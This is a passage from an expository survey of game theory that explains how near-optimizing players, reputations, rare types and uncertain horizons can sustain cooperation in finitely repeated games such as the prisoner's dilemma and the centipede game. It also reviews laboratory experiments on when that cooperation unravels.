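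Mailath and colleagues show that a set of strategies without randomizing is a contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium exactly when it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. A tolerance of 1 point therefore corresponds to payoffs that are off by up to half a point, and Weinstein and Yildiz found that defection is the only outcome within that same distance. Cooperation that passes only the ex ante test may not be an equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs.

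Mailath and colleagues also mention a compromise in Radner's paper. Players look forward from each decision, as in the contemporaneous measure, but average the gain over the rounds still to come. With n rounds left, planning to defect only in the last one gains an average of 2/n per round. If ε is 0.1, players can forgo this gain as long as at least 20 rounds remain, so they can cooperate for 81 of 100 rounds and defect in the last 19. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they can cooperate for 981. The final stretch of defection stays the same length in a longer game, much as it did when the players suspected each other of playing tit-for-tat.

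### Why cartels survive the stricter test

Cooperation is unusually difficult for near-optimizers in the prisoner's dilemma, because even the smallest act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by a whole point. A firm, by contrast, can reduce its output by any amount, however small. Benoît and Krishna credit Chou and Geanakoplos with a theorem about games in which choices vary continuously and the one-period equilibrium is inefficient. According to the theorem, any tolerance above zero, applied to total payoffs at every point in the game, supports almost any outcome if the game is long enough and the players are patient.

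The two-firm version of the market above shows how this works. In the one-period equilibrium each firm produces 8 and earns 32. Suppose the firms follow this plan, and return to producing 8 if either departs from it:

| Periods left | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Best profit from cheating now | Later profit lost by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 6 | 36 | 40.5 | 5.14 or more |
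| 3 | 7 | 35 | 36.13 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 33.75 | 34.03 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 32.39 | 32.40 | 0 |

In the last period, each firm produces 7.9, although producing 8.05 would earn it about 0.01 more. When both firms hold back this way, each earns 0.39 more than in the one-period equilibrium. The prospect of losing that 0.39 sustains more restraint in the period before, which creates a larger sum to lose, and so on. With four periods left, the full cartel is already stable. The only profitable departure from the plan gains a firm about 0.01, whether measured at the start of the game or when the firm would depart.

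The objection about the last round defeats Radner's approach in the prisoner's dilemma, but much of it still holds in the market he had in mind. The difference depends on whether players can cooperate a little while giving up very little of their own payoff.

### What could justify a fixed ε

The reason a player would leave ε unclaimed also affects which measure is appropriate. Levine reads ε as the analyst's error. Real payoffs include small costs and motives that the model omits, and ε is the most by which the model could be wrong. This is a good reason to allow some tolerance, but it supports the contemporaneous measure, because an omitted motive would have to be worth 2 points in round 100 to explain cooperation there.

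Rubinstein, in *Finite Horizon Paradoxes*, a chapter of a book on bounded rationality, discusses ε as the payoff a player loses by changing an established habit. A firm may have to retrain the people who carry out its strategy, or a person may dislike breaking with convention. Rubinstein is not persuaded, because a loss large enough to outweigh the last-round gain would equally explain cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. If players ignore a gain of 2 points, the explanation no longer depends on the number of rounds.

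The effort of computation can explain why someone settles on a plan before a long game without studying how it ends. Skipping the analysis is sensible if it takes more effort than 2 points are worth. But in round 100 the player has hardly anything left to compute and only has to notice that 5 is more than 3.

Keeping count of the rounds is a more lasting burden. Rubinstein describes a game in which stopping in the last round gains 2. He models strategies as simple machines and subtracts a fixed amount from a player's payoff for every internal state the machine needs. A machine that always continues needs one state, while a machine that stops in round 100 needs 100, because it has to count. It is then an equilibrium for both players to continue forever if the amount subtracted per state is at least 2/99, or about 0.02, which is almost exactly Radner's figure. However, the players have to choose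 their machines before the game starts, and a screen that displayed the round number would remove the need to count.

Mailath and colleagues examine the idea that players are content with a good result, and find problems with both measures. On the ex ante measure, a player works out the payoffs of whole strategies but fails to foresee that the opponent will want to defect at the end. If the players committed to their strategies in advance, this is not a mistake, but then there is no reason to ask whether later choices make sense. On the contemporaneous measure, the player has already done all the calculations needed to find the best choice and then declines to make it.

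They think evolution or imitation could be a better basis. If successful strategies spread slowly, or people copy others whose payoffs they can observe only roughly, small differences in payoff may persist for a long time. But these processes act on how well a strategy does over the whole game, so they support the ex ante measure, which allows players to pass up 2 points in round 100. This seems the best defence of Radner's averages. However, it describes a population that is still learning, and gives no reason to think ε would stay the same as people gain experience.

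Rubinstein concludes that no approach of this kind resolves the paradox. He doubts that people would stop such a game immediately, even if it were fairly short and they had all the time and ability needed to analyse it, because induction is a mathematical tool that people don't use in everyday reasoning.

### Rosenthal's errors in the centipede

Rosenthal took a different approach in the 1981 article that introduced the centipede game. His players try to make the better choice at each node but sometimes fail, more often when less is at stake. He suggested that players might expect this of each other because people make mistakes, may not think a full analysis worth the trouble, may be simplifying a game with uncertainties too complicated to model, or may have a different idea of what is rational.

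As an illustration, Rosenthal supposed that a player makes the better choice with probability min(1, 0.5 + 0.4D), where D is the difference in expected payoff between the two choices. The player is equally likely to make either choice when D is zero and never errs when D is 1.25 or more. Rosenthal also assumed that this rule is common knowledge among the players.

At node 10, player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by moving on, so D is 1 and player 2 stops with probability 0.9. At node 9, player 1 gets 8 by stopping. Moving on is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, so D is 0.7 and player 1 stops with probability 0.78. Rosenthal carried the calculation back one more node. The table continues it to the start of the game, assuming that players allow for their own later errors as well as the other player's.

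| Node | Who decides | Payoff from stopping | Expected payoff from moving on | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Player 2 | 11 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | Player 1 | 8 | 7.30 | 0.22 |
| 8 | Player 2 | 9 | 8.64 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Player 1 | 6 | 6.01 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 7 | 7.45 | 0.68 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 4 | 5.04 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 5 | 7.03 | 1 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3 | 7.03 | 1 |
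| 1 | Player 1 | 0 | 4.95 | 1 |

At node 7, the fourth from the end, moving on becomes slightly better than stopping. If player 1 moves on, she gets 5 if player 2 stops at node 8, which has probability 0.645, and an average of 7.85 otherwise. Her expected payoff is therefore 6.01, compared with 6 for stopping. Moving on is not an error at node 7 or any earlier node, and the players are certain to do it at the first four nodes.

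The errors compound because a chance of error at one node reduces the loss from erring at the node before it. A 10% chance that player 2 moves on at node 10 cuts the loss from moving on at node 9 from 1 to 0.7. Player 1 therefore errs more often at node 9, which cuts the loss at node 8 to 0.36. If everyone erred 10% of the time regardless of the loss, the errors could not compound, and stopping would remain the better choice at all ten nodes.

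Very small errors can suffice. If the coefficient in the rule is 0.49 instead of 0.4, player 2 errs only 1% of the time at node 10, but moving on still becomes the better choice at node 2, and therefore at node 1. If it is 0.5, nobody errs at any node and player 1 stops immediately. Doubling all the payoffs would have the same effect. Rosenthal acknowledged that the coefficient depends on the scale of the payoffs and that readers might find both the exact rule and the common knowledge of it hard to believe. He claimed only that some compounding occurs whenever the probability of an error depends strongly enough on the payoff it loses. Quantal response equilibrium, a later theory, is a smoother version of the same idea in which even errors that lose a large payoff keep some small probability.

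Rosenthal expected the same process to deter entry in the chain-store game, but under his rule it does not. In the last town, the store gains 2 by accommodating, which is enough to rule out errors. Even if the rule allowed some errors, they would not grow, because entrant 20 faces the same choice after a fight in town 19 as after accommodation. The fight deters nobody and the store gives up the full 2, unless entrants also learn from the store's past actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, Rosenthal's rule leads each player to cooperate about 7% of the time in every round. The centipede is different because moving on changes the remaining payoffs, so a later error by one player directly benefits the other.

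### Sixty seconds of the prisoner's dilemma

Friedman and Oprea tested near-optimal play by changing how quickly people could respond to each other. Students played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in pairs 32 times, changing partners after each game. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and points accumulated throughout. A second version divided the 60 seconds into eight rounds, and a third allowed only a single decision. The possible earnings were the same in all three versions.

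If players optimize exactly and need some minimum time to react, the standard induction applies even to the continuous version, and both should defect from the start. But in the later matches, after behaviour had settled, the median pair cooperated 89% of the time in the continuous version, 25% with eight rounds and never with a single decision. In the continuous version, the median rate of mutual cooperation reached 100% within five seconds and stayed there until the last few seconds.

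Friedman and Oprea explain this by adapting Radner's argument. In their game, a player earns 10 points when both cooperate, x for defecting on a cooperator, y when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let τ be the share of the 60 seconds that a player needs to react. A player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible timing. The median reaction took 0.6 seconds, so τ was about 0.01. With x = 18 and y = 4, the loss is at most 0.12 points out of about 10. With eight rounds, τ is 1/8 and the loss can reach 1.5 points.

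Friedman and Oprea also predict the median rate of cooperation by assuming that people start to defect at times spread evenly over the last part of the game. The predicted rate is 1 − √2xτ/(10 − y), or zero where this is negative.

| Payoffs (x, y) | Continuous: observed | Continuous: predicted | Eight rounds: observed | Eight rounds: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93% | 97% | 75% | 59% |
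| 18, 4 | 89% | 96% | 50% | 47% |
| 14, 8 | 91% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

They had built the formula after seeing these results, so they tested it in new sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 rounds in the same 60 seconds. Players never established cooperation with two or four rounds. Cooperation then rose as the rounds became shorter, and with 60 rounds it was not far below the level in continuous time. It stayed close to the formula's predictions throughout, which is impressive because the formula was not fitted to any of the new data. The results also show that the exact-optimizing prediction fails badly in an ordinary game of 60 discrete rounds with a known end.

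This is weaker evidence for a fixed tolerance, because the model lets ε rise with reaction time. In the eight-round game with x = 18 and y = 4, ε reaches as much as 1.5 points out of 10, which is not small. Friedman and Oprea concede that many other epsilon-equilibria exist and that they have not fully justified their choice among them. They also note that the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which uses behavioural types, likewise predicts less cooperation when x or y is higher, but gives no formula for how much less.

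The experiment also does not show whether people judge a gain against the whole game or on its own when they choose, because shorter rounds made the last-round gain small on both measures. Friedman and Oprea paid 5 cents a point. With x = 18, defecting on a cooperator gained a player 5 cents in the last of eight rounds but less than 1 cent in the last of 60. In Radner's argument, the last round keeps its full value as the game gets longer, so a direct test would need many more rounds, with defection in the last one still worth 5 cents.

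## The objection that small changes can support almost any outcome

Whether a departure from exact rationality counts as small depends on the length of the game. A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the store deters entry in a game of 20 towns but not in a game of five. A tolerance of 0.02 points a round permits cooperation over a hundred rounds but not over ten.

### Two limits that disagree

Suppose the chain-store game has N towns and the store is tough with probability δ. If N stays fixed while δ shrinks to zero, the ordinary store's average payoff falls to 2 per town, as in Selten's solution, once δ is below (1/2)ᴺ. If δ stays fixed while N grows, entrants come in only in roughly the last log₂(1/δ) towns, so the average approaches 5. Both calculations describe a very long game with very little doubt about the store's type, but they give different answers because they take the two limits in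 a different order.

When N grows and δ shrinks, the outcome depends on how fast each changes relative to the other. The share of towns in which the store deters entry is about 1 − log₂(1/δ)/N. This share stays near one half if δ halves with every second town added to the game, and near zero if δ halves with every town added. Selten's prediction therefore holds in long games only if doubt about the store shrinks exponentially with the number of towns.

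The same disagreement appears in the prisoner's dilemma, both with a small chance that a player is a tit-for-tat type and with Radner's tolerance ε. If nobody randomizes, constant defection is the only outcome when ε is below 1/N, and steady cooperation becomes possible when ε reaches 2/N.

Neither order of limits is correct, because a forecaster faces one game with one length and has to estimate how much doubt or tolerance the players have. The exact prediction is a sound approximation for some combinations of game length and doubt or tolerance, and a very bad one for others.

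### Choosing the rare type

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why the rare type should play tit-for-tat. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows how strongly the outcome depends on that choice. The ordinary folk theorem allows almost any outcome in an endless game. Their version covers finite games in which each player has a small probability δ of being a rare type. If the game is long enough, a theorist can choose the rare type's behaviour to approximate any feasible average payoffs above the level that players can guarantee themselves (1 in the prisoner's dilemma).

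Their simpler proof starts with any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 on average. The rare type follows this pattern until either player departs from it, then always defects. Everyone assumes that a player who departs is ordinary, so both players then defect for the rest of the game.

Suppose n rounds remain and a player's average from the pattern is v. Departing earns at most 5 + (n − 1) = n + 4. Following the pattern earns about nv if the other player is the rare type. If the other player is ordinary, the worst that can happen is 0 in this round and 1 in each later round. So following is better when

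δnv + (1 − δ)(n − 1) ≥ n + 4, or n ≥ (5 − δ)/(δ(v − 1)).

While that many rounds remain, ordinary players behave exactly like rare ones, so nobody learns which type the other player is, and the probability of the rare type stays at δ. The table applies the formula to the player who gets less from each pattern.

| Pattern that the rare types follow | Average payoffs | Rounds that must remain for the pattern to be safe, δ = 1% | δ needed to start the pattern in a 100-round game |
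|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Player 2 always cooperates, player 1 only in every second round | 4, 1.5 | 998 | 9.8% |
| Both cooperate in every tenth round and defect in the others | 1.2, 1.2 | 2,495 | 24% |

In a game of 100,000 rounds, then, three theorists can agree that 99% of players are ordinary and still forecast different payoffs. One can forecast about 3 for each player, another about 4 for the first player and 1.5 for the second, and the third about 1.2 for each. A fourth can forecast about 1.5 for the first player and 4 for the second.

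In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is mutual defection, which is also the equilibrium of a single round. Other games allow harsher punishments than the single-round equilibrium. In the two-firm market of the last section, that equilibrium gives each firm a profit of 32, but a firm can push its rival's profit down to zero by flooding the market. Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem covers such games, so the two firms might settle on almost any profits above zero. However, flooding the market also ruins the firm that does it, so a firm needs a reason to carry out the punishment.

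The proof divides the game into three stages:

1. In the first and by far the longest stage, both players follow the chosen pattern. A departure sets off a fixed number of rounds in which each holds the other to the minimum, and a departure during the punishment starts it again. Then they return to the pattern.
2. In the second stage, players finish any punishment still under way. A new departure has no effect until the third stage.
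3. In the third stage, the rare type plays the one-round equilibrium, unless the other player alone departed in the second stage. In that case it punishes until the game ends.

Only the punishment in the third stage needs a rare type, because ordinary players carry out the earlier punishments for fear of being punished themselves. The last two stages have a fixed length, so in a long game the first stage takes up nearly all the rounds.

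This proof also assumes that if a player departs from the plan in the second stage, the opponent will conclude that the player is the rare type. The theorem fails if the opponent concludes the opposite. David Kreps objected that this dependence might make the equilibrium unstable. Fudenberg and Maskin replied with a version in which the rare type occasionally makes random moves during the second stage. Since ordinary players never depart from the plan in that stage, Bayes' rule then implies that a player who does is the rare type.

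### A type that changes nothing

Some types have no effect, however probable they are. Suppose there is a 1% chance, or even a 90% chance, that Row is a type that always defects. In the last round, an ordinary Row and Column both defect, whatever Column thinks of Row. Nothing that happens in the round before can change this, so they defect there too, and the usual induction runs back to round 1. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that adding a type that always cooperates makes no difference either.

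Unlike these two, tit-for-tat and Fudenberg and Maskin's types base their later actions on what the opponent does now, and they keep doing so when an ordinary player no longer would. The sceptic is therefore objecting to the theorist's freedom to choose how the rare type responds. How rare the type is affects how long the game has to be, but its responses determine which outcome appears.

### Rational twins

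Weinstein and Yildiz prove that admitting only rational types, whose payoffs are the sum of what they earn in each round, does not limit this freedom unless one also restricts the payoffs or the beliefs. For any behavioural type, they construct a "twin" who maximizes such a sum and whose only reasonable plan is to do what the behavioural type does.

Their construction relies on a player that does not know its own payoffs. In a ten-round game, for example, a twin of tit-for-tat could get 0.05 in each round if its own move is the right one and 0.95 if the other player makes a particular favourable move. One of the twin's two moves is right throughout the game, but it does not know which. It thinks the favourable move is 50% likely in each of the first nine rounds, whatever it does. In the tenth round, the favourable move is certain if the twin has followed tit-for-tat until then, and at most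 50% likely otherwise.

Abandoning tit-for-tat early can improve the twin's own moves in at most nine rounds, for a total gain of at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. But it lowers the expected value of the last round's favour by at least 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the twin keeps playing tit-for-tat. In the tenth round the twin has no more favours to earn, but by then it can tell from the other player's moves which of its own moves is right, and this is always the tit-for-tat move.

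The twin's beliefs fit an unusual set of opponents, but in the model it nearly always meets an ordinary one. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore set all the twin's payoffs to zero whenever the opponent is ordinary, so its choice of plan depends only on the unlikely case in which the opponent is not. With a dose of 1%, the model can assign 98.9% probability to two ordinary players, just under 1% to a twin facing an ordinary player, and 0.1% to all the other types the construction needs.

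An ordinary Column still sees a 1% chance that Row will play tit-for-tat, so ordinary players have the same equilibria as before. This makes it very hard to tell irrationality from incomplete information by watching people play. *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) shows that the two models' outcome frequencies can be arbitrarily close. In the example they differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher with a limited number of recorded games could not reject one model and keep the other.

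So cooperation that lasts until near the end of a game is not by itself evidence that anyone is irrational or suspects anyone else of being irrational. But the twin is hardly a more natural opponent to worry about than a stubborn reciprocator. Weinstein and Yildiz do not know how far their result extends to players who know their own payoffs, which they call an important question for future work. The construction also needs large differences in payoffs, since tit-for-tat has no twin if it is common knowledge that every payoff is within half a point of its standard value.

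### Beliefs about beliefs

The worry extends beyond repeated games. Weinstein and Yildiz's earlier article, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), illustrates it with a game from Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks gets x if the other also attacks and x − 1 otherwise, while a player who holds back gets 0. If it is common knowledge that x is 0.4, both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is both holding back.

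Now suppose x is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms receipt, and the computers go on confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost. After many messages, both players know that x is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many layers. Even so, neither attacks:

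- If x is −0.4, player 1 holds back, since attacking loses money whatever player 2 does.
- If player 2 has received nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that x is −0.4, so player 2 holds back.
- If player 1 has sent a message and had no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that player 2 received nothing. Attacking would earn at most 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.6 = −0.27, so player 1 holds back. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

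If the alternative value of x is 1.2 instead of −0.4, the outcome reverses. Player 1 attacks when x is 1.2, so a player 2 who has received no message also attacks. A player 1 who has had no reply then expects at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.07 from attacking. Both players attack after any number of messages. After a thousand messages, the players in the two versions have the same knowledge about x through about a thousand layers, but they attack in one version and not in the other.

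By the structure theorem, small changes in players' beliefs can support different outcomes whenever a game has more than one rationalizable choice. A choice is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of choices that are not a best reply to any belief about the remaining choices. For any rationalizable choice and any number of layers of belief, there are players whose beliefs almost match the original ones through that many layers and for whom that choice is the only rationalizable one. Any further criterion for selecting one of the original equilibria is therefore unreliable, because the selected equilibrium gives the wrong answer for some of these nearly identical players.

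The theorem assumes that, for each choice, some possible payoffs would make it best whatever the others do. Dynamic games satisfy this only with an extra assumption about random slips. Chen (2012) took up that case in *A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games*. For infinitely repeated games, Weinstein and Yildiz reach a stronger conclusion than the folk theorem in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. Any feasible payoffs above the guaranteed level are the only rationalizable payoffs for some slightly different beliefs, even if players with those beliefs take the form of the repeated game and the discount factor to be common knowledge.

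How alarming this is depends on what counts as a small change. In both versions of the attack game, the players initially assign only a 50% probability to x being 0.4. Reputation models are stricter, since they keep the original game very likely from the outset. Under that condition, according to work by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris that Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, a nearby game can select holding back but none can select attacking. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* adds that the 2007 theorem relaxes every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which in many settings is an unnecessarily demanding test. If a game has only one rationalizable outcome, such as defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, small changes in beliefs do not disturb it.

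### A length that everyone almost knows

Cooperation can also appear in the prisoner's dilemma when everyone has standard payoffs and optimizes exactly. Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* changes only what the players know about the number of rounds. They always know it to within one round and nearly always know it exactly. In the journal version, *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), the number of rounds also differs from its average by only an exponentially small amount. Even so, a Nash equilibrium can approximate any feasible payoffs above what each player can guarantee.

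A simpler example than Neyman's shows why such slight ignorance matters. Suppose the game lasts at least 100 rounds, and after round 100 and each later round there is a 75% chance of another. An umpire draws the length in advance and gives each player a hint. Player 1 hears "100 or 101", "102 or 103", and so on. Player 2 hears "100", "101 or 102", "103 or 104", and so on. Each player cooperates until the last round their hint allows, then defects. If either player defects earlier, both defect in every round after that.

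If the length is 101, player 1 has heard "100 or 101" and defects in round 101, while player 2 has heard "101 or 102" and still cooperates. Whatever the length, both cooperate in every round but the last, when exactly one of them defects. A player who has heard two numbers could instead defect one round before the earlier number to avoid being exploited. With a 75% chance of continuing, this earns exactly as much as following the plan, and with a higher chance it earns less. The induction cannot start because there is no longest possible game. If the game could never go past round 200, both players would defect in that round if they reached it, and cooperation would unravel.

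*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) relaxes the assumption in another way: each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when the deadlines are so strongly correlated that the ending time is close to common knowledge.

### Players with limited machinery

In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman also studies players whose strategies have limited complexity, modeling each strategy as a machine with internal states. The current state determines the next move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. Rubinstein's machines in the last section lose some payoff for every state they use, whereas Neyman's can use states up to a fixed limit without losing any.

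For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both limits lie between N^(1/k) and Nᵏ, there is an equilibrium in which the players average within 1/k of the 3 points from steady cooperation. With k = 10, a machine can have as many as N¹⁰ states, even though counting to the last round takes only about N. The limit still has an effect because, in these equilibria, the players begin with long, randomly chosen sequences of moves that each machine has to follow correctly, and this leaves too few states for counting.

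Limiting even one player's machine can allow cooperation, as long as the limit grows with the number of rounds, N, but more slowly than exponentially. If both machines can have exponentially many states, the original equilibria return and the players defect throughout. A machine that remembers every move its opponent has made in a 100-round game needs about 10³⁰ states, so a limit below that level is plausible, but it is less plausible that people would deliberately fill their memories in order to cooperate.

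Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, uses a much tighter restriction. Each player chooses one probability and has to apply it at every decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the probability of following the grim strategy in a given round. Otherwise the player does the opposite, defecting while nobody has defected yet and cooperating afterwards. Seven proves that it is an equilibrium for both to follow the grim strategy all the time if and only if

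(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

where H is the horizon. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so three rounds are enough.

The condition comes from comparing a one-time gain with the average loss that follows. If a player lowers the probability slightly below 1, their first defection is about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds. It gains T − R = 2 once, then costs at least R − P = 2 in every remaining round, and on average (H − 1)/2 rounds remain. Lowering the probability further makes the first defection come earlier, which increases the loss. Defecting only in the last round would be profitable, but a player who has to use the same probability throughout cannot choose that plan.

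Seven's three-node centipede has the same incentives as Rosenthal's game cut off after node 3. Suppose player 2 always moves on and player 1 moves on with the same probability p at both of player 1's nodes, 1 and 3. Player 1 then earns 2p(1 − p) + p² = 2p − p² on average, which is highest when p is 1. Stopping at node 3 would pay 2 instead of 1, but player 1 cannot stop there more often without also stopping more often at node 1, which pays 0. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 stops at once.

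This greatly restricts what players can do, even if the rule is simple, and the result depends on which two ways of acting the theorist allows. If the probability applied to plain cooperation and defection, neither player's rule would respond to the other's moves, and both would always defect. The theorist can choose the rules here, much as Fudenberg and Maskin could choose the rare type.

### What evidence can exclude

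Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that the reputation approach could still be useful despite their theorem, because one could argue for or against an equilibrium based on the type of irrationality it requires.

By that standard, the pattern above with payoffs of 4 and 1.5 is a good candidate for rejection. It depends on a rare kind of player 2 who accepts exploitation in every second round but defects forever if player 1 is kinder than the pattern requires. Tit-for-tat is much easier to defend, because it is simple and people have some experience of it.

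Evidence about how likely players think the rare type is also helps answer the objection. In a 100-round game, the argument above supports steady cooperation if each player thinks the rare type is at least 2.5% likely, but it requires 24% to support cooperation in every tenth round. In a ten-round game, it requires 24% even for steady cooperation. These conditions are sufficient, so smaller probabilities might also work, but we can't assume that every outcome is possible in a game of realistic length.

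Evidence about players' types is hard to collect, because the important part of a type is how it responds to moves that seldom occur. If two players cooperate for ninety rounds, their play doesn't show whether either would have forgiven a defection in round 5.

### Predictions that hold for many types

Some predictions do not require a complete list of types. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) consider a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. Suppose there is some chance that the long-lived player is a type that always makes the move an ordinary long-lived player would most like to commit to. Then the ordinary player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound, which approaches the payoff from commitment as the player becomes more patient.

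Other types hardly matter in the chain-store game because the doubling argument still applies. If entrants initially assign a probability of one in a thousand to the store always fighting, the limit remains nine entries even if they also suspect it of fighting only in odd-numbered towns, always giving in, or anything else. Each fight still at least doubles the probability that the store always fights. In an endless series of towns, a store that values each town's payoff at 0.99 of the previous one's can therefore secure an average of at least 0.99⁹ × 5 = 4.57, even if all nine entries come at the start.

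Fudenberg and Levine have to modify the result for games in which players move in turn, because opponents may never see the behaviour that would convince them. This doesn't hurt the store in the chain-store game, because it gets 5 whenever an entrant stays out, even though that entrant learns nothing. But it can hurt borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's lending game. Suppose 1% of borrowers always repay and the others plan to renege on any loan. Every lender refuses to lend, so planning to renege never reduces a borrower's payoff. However many rounds there are, this is a Nash equilibrium in which borrowers get 10 a round instead of the 60 they would get by repaying a loan.

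The bound is also of little use in the prisoner's dilemma. Against opponents who play only once, the best commitment is to defect, which gives a bound of 1 point a round, and any player can guarantee that anyway. Weinstein and Yildiz note that when both players are long-lived, the outcome depends on which other types, such as tit-for-tat, are possible. Predicting cooperation therefore requires knowing how each player expects the other to respond, while predicting deterrence requires only a single assumption about the store.

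## What experiments with people show about why cooperation lasts and when it unravels

In laboratory experiments, people regularly cooperate in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas and choose to continue in centipede games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) traces the evidence for this back to 1950. Researchers disagree about why people do this and whether they stop with enough practice.

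The theories in the earlier sections suggest three explanations for cooperation. People may be unsure about each other and protect a reputation, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues. They may actually prefer to cooperate with someone who cooperates with them. Or they may be near-optimizers who ignore small losses. A fourth possibility is that people are slow to learn, in which case cooperation should shrink with practice. Several explanations could be true at once. Experimenters try to separate them by removing players' uncertainty about each other, removing future rounds, changing the payoffs, or letting people play many more games.

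### Changing what players can suspect

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly in 1993. One group, the Partners, played 20 games of ten rounds each. Two other groups did the same, but their opponent might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other. The Strangers played 200 single-round games, so they could not build a reputation with anyone.

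Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarize the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50% chance of facing a computer and lowest among the Strangers. The Partners and the 0.1% group fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of the people in each of the three ten-round groups cooperated in round 1. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round.

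People therefore cooperate more when they are more likely to meet a reciprocator, as the reputation model predicts. But 50% is a very high chance. With payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the grim strategy does better than constant defection over ten rounds if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above 15%. The computers in the 50% group therefore gave people a good reason to cooperate even if no human imitated them. In the 0.1% group the computers gave almost no reason, so people there must have cooperated because of what they already believed about one another or because they liked cooperating.

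Some people evidently do like to cooperate. The Strangers still cooperated in the last ten of their 200 rounds, though less than 30% of the time. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruists and that cooperative reputations are "well-deserved". On this view, reputation and real preference both sustain cooperation, because selfish players imitate altruists who really exist.

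Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tried to measure the two motives separately in 2012. In their game, the second mover chose one response in case the current round was the last and another in case the game continued. Between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only if more rounds would follow, and so were protecting future gains. Embrey and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons, which supports the explanation based on reputation over the one based on preference.

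### Removing the doubt

If cooperation depends on doubt about the other player's type, it should collapse when the doubt is gone. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 students in the turn-taking version of the ten-round game, where only the second mover has a reputation to build. Each student played five games against different opponents. The students then unexpectedly learned that they would play five more games against new people and that some of their earlier choices would be revealed. In half of the sessions, both players saw the other's full record. In the other half, only the second mover saw a record, so second movers' own records stayed hidden.

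Once a second mover's record shows that they have answered cooperation with defection, they can no longer pass for a tit-for-tat player, so by the usual induction the first mover should defect from round 1. The theory therefore predicts a large fall in cooperation when records are visible. Cooperation instead rose slightly, though the overall difference between sessions with and without visible records was only marginally significant. Among first movers who had usually opened with defection, 73% switched to usually opening with cooperation when they could see the second mover's record, compared with 32% when they could not. Only 26% of the second movers whose records marked them as selfish defected at the first opportunity in their later games.

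Trusting first movers cooperated much less at the start when their opponent's record showed early defection. But they seem to have used the record to predict how long cooperation would last, rather than to identify the opponent's type. If an opponent has usually cooperated until round 7, it makes sense to cooperate until round 6, even though the opponent is plainly selfish.

Cox and colleagues turn this into a model. Each player assigns a probability to every round in which the opponent might start to defect and chooses the best reply, without asking whether a rational opponent would behave that way. If players think all 11 possibilities are equally likely, from defecting at once to never defecting first, the first mover should cooperate for nine rounds and the second mover for eight. These players optimize, but their beliefs come from experience and guesswork, not an equilibrium.

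A defender of the reputation approach could answer that a player's record rules out tit-for-tat but not every behavioural type. Someone who cooperates until round 7 in every game might be committed to doing exactly that. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem is flexible enough to allow such a type, but assuming it gives up the simple type that made the theory attractive.

Conversations between teammates also count against the equilibrium version of the theory. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had teams of two play the repeated game and recorded what the teammates wrote to each other. Embrey and colleagues report that the teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be thinking the same. Cox and colleagues found no sign in the messages that any team was trying to pass for an irrational player.

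### People who cooperate without a future

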